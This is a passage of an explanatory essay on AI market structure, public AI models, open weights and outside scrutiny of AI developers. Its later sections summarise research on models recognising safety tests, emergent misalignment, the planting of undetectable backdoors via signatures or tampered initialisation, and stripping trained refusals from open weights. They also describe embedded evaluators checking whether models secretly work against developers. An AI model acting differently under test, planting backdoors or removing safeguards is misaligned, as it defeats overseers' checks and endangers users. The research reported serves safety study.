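Nathan Sanders and Schneier would have public institutions build and run AI models, and leave private companies free to compete with them. They call this a *public option*, after the proposal for a government health insurer that would compete with private ones. Ganesh Sitaraman, the co-author of the case for utility regulation, developed the idea with Alex Pascal in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), published at Vanderbilt University. They argue that a government that relies on a few contractors for its most important technology pays too much and loses the expertise to judge what it is buying. They want the government to build its own computing capacity and models with its own staff, and also to regulate the private companies as utilities.

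A public option lowers prices only if customers would accept the public model. If that model can sort a hospital's letters for $3 per million tokens, a private company can't charge $15 for the same work, but it can still charge $15 for harder work that the public model does badly. Companies that host open models already put this kind of pressure on prices. A public option adds some assurance that the pressure will last, because a government agency wouldn't stop publishing models over a change in business strategy, as Meta did. The agency's budget would depend on politicians, though, and a new government could close it.

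Switzerland has built the clearest example, Apertus. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. The universities' governing board helps fund the work, and the developers trained the model on an existing public supercomputer, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Stored at one byte per parameter, the larger version fits on a single H200 chip, while Kimi K3 needs at least a dozen.

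The developers published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with the training code, copies of the model saved during training, and the means to reconstruct the training data. They excluded text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, including text collected before the request. A commercial developer has little reason to be that careful, because its rivals would still train on the material.

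Apertus's developers compared its abilities to those of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. Nathan Sanders and Schneier admit that it "doesn't seriously compete" with the newest closed models, but they praise its transparency and respect for copyright, and hope such projects will push companies to behave better. Apertus is weak evidence for that hope, because a business that wants a free model can download a much stronger one from Moonshot or Z.ai, which leaves closed developers no need to respond to Apertus. It is better evidence that a public body can publish nearly everything about a large model and comply with strict data rules.

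A government could try to match the best models, and the cost of training might not be the main obstacle. If a leading model cost $2 billion to train, training one a year would cost about $6 per American, roughly what a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would pay each person annually. The government would also have to find the chips and hire researchers whom private companies pay extremely well.

If a public model became capable enough to be dangerous, the government would have to decide, as private developers do, whether to publish it or keep it behind filters. Building it would do nothing to restrain private models. The government would also compete with companies it regulates, and might write rules that favoured itself. Citizens would need protection from officials who wanted the public chatbot to praise them. Publishing the weights, as the Swiss did, would at least let outsiders test the model's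 answers.

Shared public computing is a more modest step, in which the government pays for chips and lets universities or small companies use them. The US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource in 2024, California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, and the European Union has been adding AI chips to its shared supercomputers. A public cluster could run a model like K3 for a hospital that can't afford a million-dollar server. The state could also require users to test their models as a condition of access, which would give it a small say over safety. None of the profits would come back to the public, and much of the money would go to Nvidia. Nathan Sanders and Schneier make a similar complaint about "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should invest in its own AI infrastructure. They say big technology companies use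 this idea to sell to governments without giving the public any control.

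## Is the market for AI models a natural monopoly?

Governments have mostly controlled companies' prices where they thought competition could not keep them low. The textbook case is a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Two water companies serving the same street would each have to dig it up and lay pipes, and the residents would pay for both sets. If the market for AI models is also a natural monopoly, a public rival to OpenAI would waste money, and a single regulated supplier makes more sense. If it isn't, regulating it as one could protect a supplier from competitors who would have charged less.

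Whether the market is a natural monopoly also affects how much antitrust law can do. Antitrust law punishes misconduct, but the owner of a natural monopoly can beat every rival without misbehaving, as McNish points out in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*. The question matters well beyond the AI industry, because forecasts that AI will make whole economies more productive assume that people can get powerful tools cheaply and switch easily to better ones, according to a 2026 OECD brief, *Artificial Intelligence Markets*.

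### The cost test

Let C(q) be the cost of supplying a quantity q, and suppose two firms would sell q₁ and q₂. The market is a natural monopoly if, however the firms might divide it,

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering customers' questions costs $5 billion a year. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses figures of about this size for OpenAI. One firm would spend $6 billion. Two firms that split the customers would still spend $5 billion between them on answers, but each would have to train a model, so together they would spend $7 billion, about 17 per cent more.

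Training gets cheaper as researchers find better methods. If the cost of training an equally good model halves every eight months, it falls to $125 million after two years. One firm could then supply the market for $5.125 billion and two firms for $5.25 billion, about 2.4 per cent more.

The market for AI models still passes the test for a natural monopoly. It would pass even if training a model cost only a dollar, because two firms would spend two dollars where one would do. Goldstein and Salib reply that high fixed costs don't always produce a natural monopoly. A ping-pong ball factory costs a lot to build and little to run, but once it reaches capacity, a second company may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first could. That argument applies to data centres, which fill up, but not to models, because an owner can copy the weights to another data centre for almost nothing.

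By the cost test alone, AI models are a natural monopoly. But a monopoly can still be worse for customers than competition, because a lone supplier can charge more than its costs. In the first example, a monopolist that charged 20 per cent above cost would collect $7.2 billion, more than the $7 billion that two competing firms would need to cover theirs. Customers would be better off paying for the second training run. When a monopoly saves only 2.4 per cent, even a small markup would leave customers worse off than competition would.

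### Why some scholars expect one or two winners

The argument that this market is a natural monopoly predates ChatGPT. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) observed that a developer's average cost per question falls as it answers more questions. He also thought the first product on the market would gain most from the data loop that he and Sitaraman later described, because it would collect data from real users before anyone else.

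Narechania accepted that duplicate software usually wastes little, because writing a program costs almost nothing compared with building a power plant and an electric grid. That is reasonable for most software but less so for the largest AI models, since $1 billion spent on a model would pay for a sizeable gas-fired power station.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, relied more on costs than on data, because they thought the effect of user data was "relatively minor". They emphasised *economies of scope*, the savings a company makes by using one asset for several businesses. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in a program, so a developer that has paid for training can enter a new market cheaply. A newcomer must pay for training and find scarce chips, data and researchers. They also cited a projection that, if trends at the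 time continued, the computing for a single training run would cost more than US GDP by 2036. No company could spend that much, but far fewer can afford training each time the cost rises.

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek concluded in 2023 that a single producer would in theory be most efficient, because building several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs, but that it would have too much power over customers. They suggested regulating the most advanced developers much as governments regulate utilities, by requiring reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier and saw less need for intervention there.

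Their later work also gives more weight to competition at the frontier. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes "fierce competition among the leading players" but still finds economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the market. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, calls the frontier "incredibly dynamic" as of October 2024 and counts at least 14 companies. The economists still took the risk of monopoly seriously, although no company had one yet.

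### The reply: cheap followers and weak network effects

Goldstein and Salib think these earlier scholars missed the success of cheap followers such as DeepSeek and a change in how developers train models.

A follower can come close to the best model for much less money. A model's abilities improve slowly as its developer adds computing power, so a company that spends a tenth as much gets a model that is only a little less capable. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million.

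Critics objected that the $5 million left out the cost of the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has published its methods. This is a good answer for a company that wants to match V3, but one that wants to match next year's best model has to do new research or wait for someone else to publish it.

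They compare the industry to a railway in a world where the cost of laying track halves every eight months. The first railway might be the only one on its route for a while, but within a few years a competitor could build alongside it for a fraction of the price. The second line would be wasteful in a sense, but the waste would soon be too small to matter.

One argument against Narechania's data loop rests on *reinforcement learning*. A developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts the weights to favour the reasoning that produced correct answers. Good problems and simulated environments are scarce, but engineers can build them without any customers. Too much training on customers' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

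Reinforcement learning makes a lack of user data less of a barrier to entry, but it may make the cost of computing power more of one. Vipra and Korinek noted that developers need more computing power when they replace human data with simulated environments. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data might become important again if models have to learn from physical work, such as an electrician's.

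They add two reasons why several developers can survive. First, customers' tastes differ, with some preferring Claude's manner or its programming and others preferring ChatGPT. Second, incumbents have already failed to keep newcomers out. In 2017 Google's researchers invented the *transformer*, the design that large language models now use. Google also had the money and the data centres, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

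### Would price rules slow innovation?

Even if AI became a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would not regulate prices for now. They rely on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. A company innovates most when rivals push it to improve but it can still profit from an improvement before they copy it. Patents work on the same principle, by giving an inventor a temporary monopoly. A few firms at the frontier might earn high profits for several months, until followers offer something similar for much less. Goldstein and Salib think this could be close to ideal.

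Traditional price regulation assumes that one company will dominate and that officials can specify what it should supply. Experts disagree deeply about which methods will produce better AI, so Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make expensive bets, even if most of them fail. This is a strong objection to setting a developer's prices and product standards. It is a much weaker objection to requiring a developer to treat independent toolmakers as it treats its own programming tool, because that rule doesn't require officials to choose a technology. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave aside companies that operate at several levels of the industry, which were Narechania and Sitaraman's main concern.

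If the AI market is competitive, public ownership of AI companies could raise less money than its supporters hope. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds profits to 1 per cent of revenue, so each earns $100 billion. A government that owned half of all four would be entitled to $200 billion a year, well short of the $350 billion that Bernie Sanders wants his fund to pay out. The public would benefit mainly through cheap AI. The scenario is only an illustration, but it shows that competition can lower prices for customers while reducing the return to owners.

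### The cost of leading and the cost of following

Goldstein and Salib use the estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. They also cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months. Under these estimates, training costs fall over time for a company that wants to match an old model and rise for one that wants to build the best new one. The table starts both companies' training costs at $1 billion and keeps the cost of serving customers at $5 billion.

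| Months from start | Training a new leading model | Extra cost if two firms do it | Matching the original model | Extra cost if two firms do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 17% | $1 billion | 17% |
| 8 | $2 billion | 29% | $500 million | 9% |
| 16 | $4 billion | 44% | $250 million | 5% |
| 24 | $8 billion | 62% | $125 million | 2.4% |

After two years, training a leading model costs 64 times as much as matching the model that led at the start. The column for leaders overstates the added cost of a second leading model if demand keeps growing. If the cost of serving customers also rose eightfold, to $40 billion, a second leading model would add only 17 per cent to the total cost. Demand has grown. Goldstein and Salib cite forecasts that OpenAI would take in more than $13 billion in 2025, and a report that by March 2026 its revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year.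 Whether the frontier moves towards monopoly depends on whether customers' spending keeps up with the cost of training.

The starting figure of $1 billion is probably too low for a leading developer. Goldstein and Salib also cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's training and serving costs could reach $7 billion that year. If serving took $5 billion of that, training took $2 billion, and duplicating the training would have added 29 per cent to the total. A developer also has to pay for researchers and failed experiments.

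In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon and Nvidia, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. These sums show that investors will finance more than one leading developer. They also give a better idea of what it costs to remain a leading developer than a $5 million training run does, and they make entry look harder, particularly because some of the money comes from companies that sell chips and data-centre capacity.

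The race to build the best model is still open. Goldstein and Salib write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past two or three years. The March report on OpenAI's revenue found Anthropic catching up. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February, and its valuation has since passed OpenAI's March valuation. K3 shows that a newcomer can still get close to both companies.

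Prices have also fallen, though less neatly than Goldstein and Salib's main example suggests. They compare OpenAI's o3, at $10 per million input tokens in January 2025, with the better GPT-5, at $1.25 in August. But OpenAI released the full o3 in April and cut its input price to $2 in June, so most of the fall came from making an existing model cheaper. GPT-5 also cost more than the discounted o3 for output tokens, at $10 per million against $8. The June cut is still a sign of competition, since a secure monopolist whose costs had fallen would have had less reason to pass on the saving.

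If followers depend on distillation, as the White House alleges of Moonshot, their costs are low partly because of the leaders' work. The leaders can raise those costs by blocking suspicious customers or persuading governments to forbid the practice. Limits on chip sales to China would also make following more expensive. Amodei supports restricting both distillation and chip sales for security reasons, and both restrictions would give closed developers more time without competition.

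Competition from followers could also leave fewer firms at the frontier. A leader that spends $8 billion on a model and has six months before cheap equivalents appear must earn more than $1.3 billion a month above its running costs to recover the cost of training. If training costs rise and the lead gets shorter, fewer companies will try to build leading models, and the frontier could shrink to one or two firms even if year-old models are nearly free.

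### McNish's five criteria

McNish thinks the cost test is almost useless by itself, because nearly all software passes it. Developing a video game costs a lot and selling another copy costs next to nothing, yet no single game dominates the market, because players want variety. He would regulate something as a natural monopoly only if it met all five criteria below. He applied them to parts of Google and Facebook, and they can also be applied to AI models.

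| Criterion | AI models |
|---|---|
| Average cost keeps falling with size, or network effects lock customers in | Met on cost. Customers can avoid lock-in by using several models |
| Products differ little | Partly met. Models are similar for routine work but differ in programming and style |
| The monopoly can be separated from the rest of the business | Partly met. Hosts already sell open models that they did not train |
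| It has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough | Not met. The lead has changed hands repeatedly |
| Regulation would serve a compelling social purpose | Probably met |

The market for AI models most clearly fails the fourth criterion. McNish wants governments to watch a market for years before they regulate it, because technology often removes the problem. Microsoft's control of computer operating systems seemed alarming in the late 1990s and mattered much less a decade later. His concerns about Google's search engine began to look dated while he was preparing his article, because chatbots had given people another way to find information. Narechania and Sitaraman would answer that a company can use those years to become too powerful to regulate. That risk is serious in a market with a settled leader, but smaller while several companies are still taking customers from each other.

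Under the fifth criterion, McNish would not regulate a market just to make its products a little cheaper. He would regulate parts of social networks and search engines because their owners can influence what people read and how they vote. Chatbots also answer questions about politics, so a lasting chatbot monopoly would be at least as worrying. He prefers competition to government supervision here, because a government that controls the only source of news is even more dangerous than a company that does.

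McNish's test also shifts attention from companies to the particular things they own. Google and Microsoft can compete on the quality and presentation of their search results, but both need an index of the web. Google's index covers about 45 billion pages, while Microsoft's covers 7 billion and reportedly cost $4.5 billion to build. Many websites admit Google's indexing program but block unfamiliar ones. McNish would consider separating the index from the search engine and requiring the index's owner to sell access to everyone.

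The closest equivalent in AI may be a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt, as Cursor and Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Moonshot made that possible by publishing the weights, without a regulator ordering it to.

The verdict would change if one company stayed clearly ahead for several years while its followers fell further behind. Vipra and Korinek described how this might happen if models became able to improve themselves. Progress could then be fast and continuous, and a company with an early lead and enough money might stay ahead. Followers now have time to catch up between advances.

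### Do open models keep prices down?

Open weights offer an unusual solution to the natural-monopoly problem because competing hosts can all sell access to a model that only one developer paid to train.

Narechania and Sitaraman don't think this will be enough, partly because a licence can forbid the competition that customers need. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required Meta's permission for any application with more than 700 million users, which let Meta exclude the rivals best placed to challenge it.

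They also expect large cloud companies to take business from the makers of open products. Amazon's DocumentDB, a database service launched in 2019 and modelled on the open-source database MongoDB, is weak evidence for this. Amazon imitated the way programs communicate with MongoDB but didn't sell MongoDB's own software, and the company behind MongoDB has grown a great deal since. That company had also changed its licence in 2018 to discourage cloud companies from reselling its work. K3's licence protects Moonshot in much the same way, but it also reduces the competition between hosts that would otherwise lower prices.

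Their strongest point is about the companies that supply the computing. Suppose a host pays $2 for the computing to produce a million tokens and charges $2.10. If cloud companies raise their price to $3, every host has to charge more than $3, even if the model's weights are free. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated than models, although they note that Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia. Open models can therefore keep the price of AI close to the price of computing, but they can't make the computing itself cheap.

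For ordinary work, competition from open models should still have a large effect on closed developers. Goldstein and Salib infer that developers can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that the best closed models can do and no open model can.

Customers have been slower to switch than this reasoning predicts. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many different models. Closed models had this share although they cost several times as much and open models often performed nearly as well. OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so other businesses may be even more reluctant to switch. The data leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines, and it predates K3.

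Some of those customers may have good reasons to pay more, such as better results on hard tasks, reliable service or distrust of Chinese suppliers. Others may not have compared prices. A free alternative restrains a closed developer only if enough customers would switch to it. Open models probably protect large buyers, who can afford to test alternatives, better than they protect small ones.

### Who pays for free models

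Competition between hosts pushes the price of using an open model down to the cost of running it, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Regulators solve this problem for a water company by letting it charge enough to recover the cost of its pipes. An open model needs someone to pay for its training and either make the money back elsewhere or accept the loss.

Meta was the best-known example, and it expected to profit from what outsiders did with Llama. Narechania and Sitaraman cite PyTorch, Meta's free tool for building models, as a precedent. It became the favourite of academic researchers, and because so many people use it, Meta can easily adopt what they invent. Google's Android phone software is also open source, and its success left customers with a choice between Google and Apple, so giving a product away can strengthen a company's own position as well as weaken a rival's.

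In April 2026 Meta released its new model Muse Spark without publishing the weights, though in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Meta no longer published its leading models as a rule. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, but easy to explain if Meta publishes a model only when it doesn't hope to profit from it directly.

Meta's change did not make the best open models disappear. Moonshot published K3 three months after Muse Spark appeared, so the supply of open models doesn't depend on any single company. But someone must still have a reason to pay for them. Moonshot can charge the larger hosts, and the Swiss government funds Apertus as a public service, though Apertus is much less capable. Nvidia perhaps has the steadiest motive because it sells the chips. This arrangement has limits, however, because cheaper models increase demand for Nvidia's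 chips, and Nvidia faces far less competition than the model developers do.

A broad American ban on Chinese models would deprive American customers of K3 and Z.ai's GLM models. The pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices would then depend largely on what Nvidia, Meta and Mistral published.

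## What publishing code and weights lets outsiders check

A US ban on Chinese open models would also deprive American researchers of models whose inner workings they can study. Many advocates of openness expect such scrutiny to make AI developers accountable, but how accountable depends on what the developers publish. Outsiders can answer different questions with the code, the weights and the training data, and some questions require access inside the company.

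### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program Northpointe sold to estimate how likely offenders are to commit another crime. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge cited the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

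Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not see how the program had weighed his answers. He argued that this denied him his right to be sentenced on accurate information. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, including the 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other evidence contradicted the scores. But it barred judges from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. It also required every such report to warn that Northpointe withholds its method and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

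The court's answer is only partly satisfactory. A defendant who confirms his 12 arrests still doesn't know whether they raised his score by one point or by five, so he can't tell which facts are worth contesting. Loomis's expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or from another state. With the formula and its weights, the expert could have recalculated the score.

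Yet outsiders made the most serious complaint about COMPAS without seeing the formula. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, analysed data on more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Mathematicians then showed that an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards when one group is rearrested more often than the other. Publishing the formula would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which kind of error matters.

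### Proving that a rule was followed

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision was fair. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. With machine learning, the code reveals only the method of learning, while the rule that decides people's cases comes from the data. A person who reads a published rule also can't be sure that officials applied it to her. Some rules are better kept secret, since tax cheats could use the formula for choosing audits to avoid being audited.

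Kroll and colleagues propose an alternative that uses cryptography. Before making any decisions, an agency publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters computed from its rule. Nobody can read the rule from the string, but the agency can't substitute another rule without being caught. For each decision, the agency then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the committed rule produced that outcome and reveals nothing else about the rule. Kroll and colleagues apply this to the American lottery for diversity visas, where applicants want to know that no official fixed the draw.

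They admit that an agency can apply a bad rule consistently. A commitment could have shown that Northpointe scored Loomis as it scored everyone else, but it would not have corrected the errors ProPublica reported. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objects that technical tools can't guarantee an unbiased result, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. So outsiders still need to compare a program's decisions with what happened to people afterwards.

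### X's recommendation code

In March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that chooses posts for its users, which let outsiders see how the final ranking worked. For each post, a model predicted how likely the user was to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added the results. The number was 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If a post had a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, the like added 0.05 to its score and the reply added 0.135.

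Readers also found labels that recorded whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company said it used them only for statistics, and deleted them.

When Twitter published the code for its recommendation system in 2023, it did not publish the weights of the prediction model, which had about 48 million parameters, or the data used to train it, so outsiders couldn't tell which posts the model predicted people would reply to. If it predicted more replies to insults, the system would promote insults, even though the code didn't mention them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) examined the system's effects without using the code. It compared the posts the system chose for volunteers with the newest posts from the accounts they followed, and found that the system amplified angry posts and hostility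 towards political opponents.

X published a new version of its code in January 2026, built around a model based on the design of its chatbot Grok. The code showed that the program still computed a weighted sum, a longer version of y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, but X left out the values of w, so readers learned less about its priorities than they had in 2023. They also had to trust that X's servers ran the published code.

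### Findings that needed the weights

Anyone with a language model's weights can calculate the exact probability the model assigns to any answer, record the numbers inside the model as it runs, and change those numbers to see how the output changes. Researchers used all three techniques in 2025.

Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. An even chance requires an average probability of about 98.6 per cent for each correct token, because 0.986⁵⁰ is about one half. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance for passages covering about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, though it had memorised little of most other books. A customer of a closed model could only estimate this chance by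 sending the same prompt many times and counting the matches, which the developer's filters might block.

Published weights also help outsiders explain why safety tests can mislead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, recorded the numbers Llama 3.3 70B computed internally as it processed test questions and ordinary requests. Using these recordings, a simple classifier could tell the two apart, and it correctly identified existing safety tests. The experiment shows that Llama had information it could use to behave better in tests, but doesn't prove that it did so.

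Other researchers had already found that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure programs, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced this fault in Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and found a pattern of internal numbers that went with the malicious answers. When they subtracted the pattern as the model ran, which an ordinary API doesn't allow, most of the bad behaviour disappeared. Subtracting the same pattern also worked on copies trained on different bad examples.

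Findings about Llama and Qwen may not hold for Claude or GPT, whose weights only their developers can study. Outsiders can reduce this problem by studying stronger open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

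### Why weights are hard to read

A weight has no meaning by itself, because a model spreads its representation of, say, France across many numbers, each of which also contributes to many other ideas. Researchers often train a second, smaller model to separate the mixture into patterns that a person can label. The American company Goodfire released such a tool for R1 in 2025. The labels are guesses that need testing, and the tool misses some patterns.

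In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a harder limit on what outsiders can check. Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves loans. The contractor plants a *backdoor*, a secret way to get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the contractor can hide the backdoor with a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model checks the least important digits of each application for a valid signature and approves the loan if it finds one. The bank could test millions of applications without ever including a valid signature, but an inspector with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks for one.

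The contractor can fool this inspector too by tampering with the random numbers that training starts from. He draws them from a distribution that looks like the usual bell curve but contains a hidden pattern, which he can exploit with his key. Cryptographers believe that no computer could tell the two distributions apart in a reasonable time, so the inspector would miss the tampering even if she had all the weights and training data.

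This second proof covers a simple kind of model with one layer of random numbers that training never changes. Nobody has shown that it extends to language models, and many real backdoors may be easy to find. But it means an inspector can't guarantee in general, from the weights, that a model contains no planted flaw. She would learn more by watching how the developer chose the random numbers.

### What the training data adds

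Ai2's Olmo models are the best example of what access to training data adds. In 2025 the institute released OLMoTrace, which searches Olmo's trillions of tokens of training text in seconds for passages that match an answer word for word. If Olmo makes a false claim, a user can look for documents that contain it. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim there, since the same claim may appear elsewhere in the data in other words.

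Researchers can also use Olmo to learn about other models. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared together in Olmo's training text. The model tended to store a relationship in a simple, regular form once the pairs had appeared together often enough. From that form, the researchers could estimate how often a term had appeared in the training text, and the method also worked on a model trained on different data. Outsiders could use it to estimate how often terms appeared in a model's training text when the developer publishes only the weights.

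Without such detail, experts can't resolve some basic safety questions. Several groups have removed dangerous biology from training data and found that their models knew much less about it. Others found that filtering didn't work on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues explain that such results are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much data they removed. The gpt-oss weights don't include that information. Ai2 and the Swiss developers of Apertus do publish their filtering methods.

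### Evaluators inside the companies

The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, long before the public could have used the model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that outsiders who test only the finished model can't catch such incidents. They don't see how the company uses its models internally or whether its monitoring works, and the model may recognise that it is in a test. People who download published weights face the same limits, because they too receive the finished model.

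In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators and promised those at Anthropic access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends confidential access on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Each company chooses its own evaluators, and the terms differ a great deal.

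| Evaluator | What it checks | Company's control | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like access | The public, through METR's risk assessments |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Training, testing and use of models | Anthropic pays Accenture | No settled reporting standard as of early October |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI agrees the access, and METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI, with public reports planned |
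| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves the employees Apollo may freely interview | The public, in two reports that OpenAI may ask to redact |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and any extra access | A board committee in full, and the public for released models only |
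| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI is the main user of the findings | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A consultancy that sells a company's products has a reason to judge it leniently, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

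OpenAI's terms, announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff take no payment and have six weeks. They can report which requests for access OpenAI refused, but they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where Apollo expects some of the worst risks to begin.

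Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement that places six Apollo people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something it can't confirm independently, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo may say so.

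In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen evaluators' access over time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That delay is sensible for a security hole attackers could exploit, but less so for a merely embarrassing finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of groups but thinks it has retreated from Altman's pledge.

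A law on mandatory testing could take the choice of evaluator and the rules on publication away from the company, but it would not give evaluators more time. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If Cooper's group makes a mistake about Llama, anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation, but only people OpenAI admits can check its internal records for what the agents missed.

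## Can safeguards survive once weights are public?

An evaluator who finds a fault in a closed model can report it to the developer, which can then fix it. Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely on protections it built in beforehand.

### What disappears and what stays

Account checks, filters, monitoring, updates and withdrawal all depend on the developer running the model, so they don't apply to copies that other people run. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases. Labels for AI-generated material also become unreliable, because people running an open model can leave out the watermark that a closed service could add to everything its model produces.

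Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse harmful requests and by keeping it from learning dangerous things. People who have the weights can remove the trained refusals, and thousands of models without them are already on Hugging Face, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with harmless data, so a hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its letters may make it less safe.

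Ignorance is harder to undo, because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

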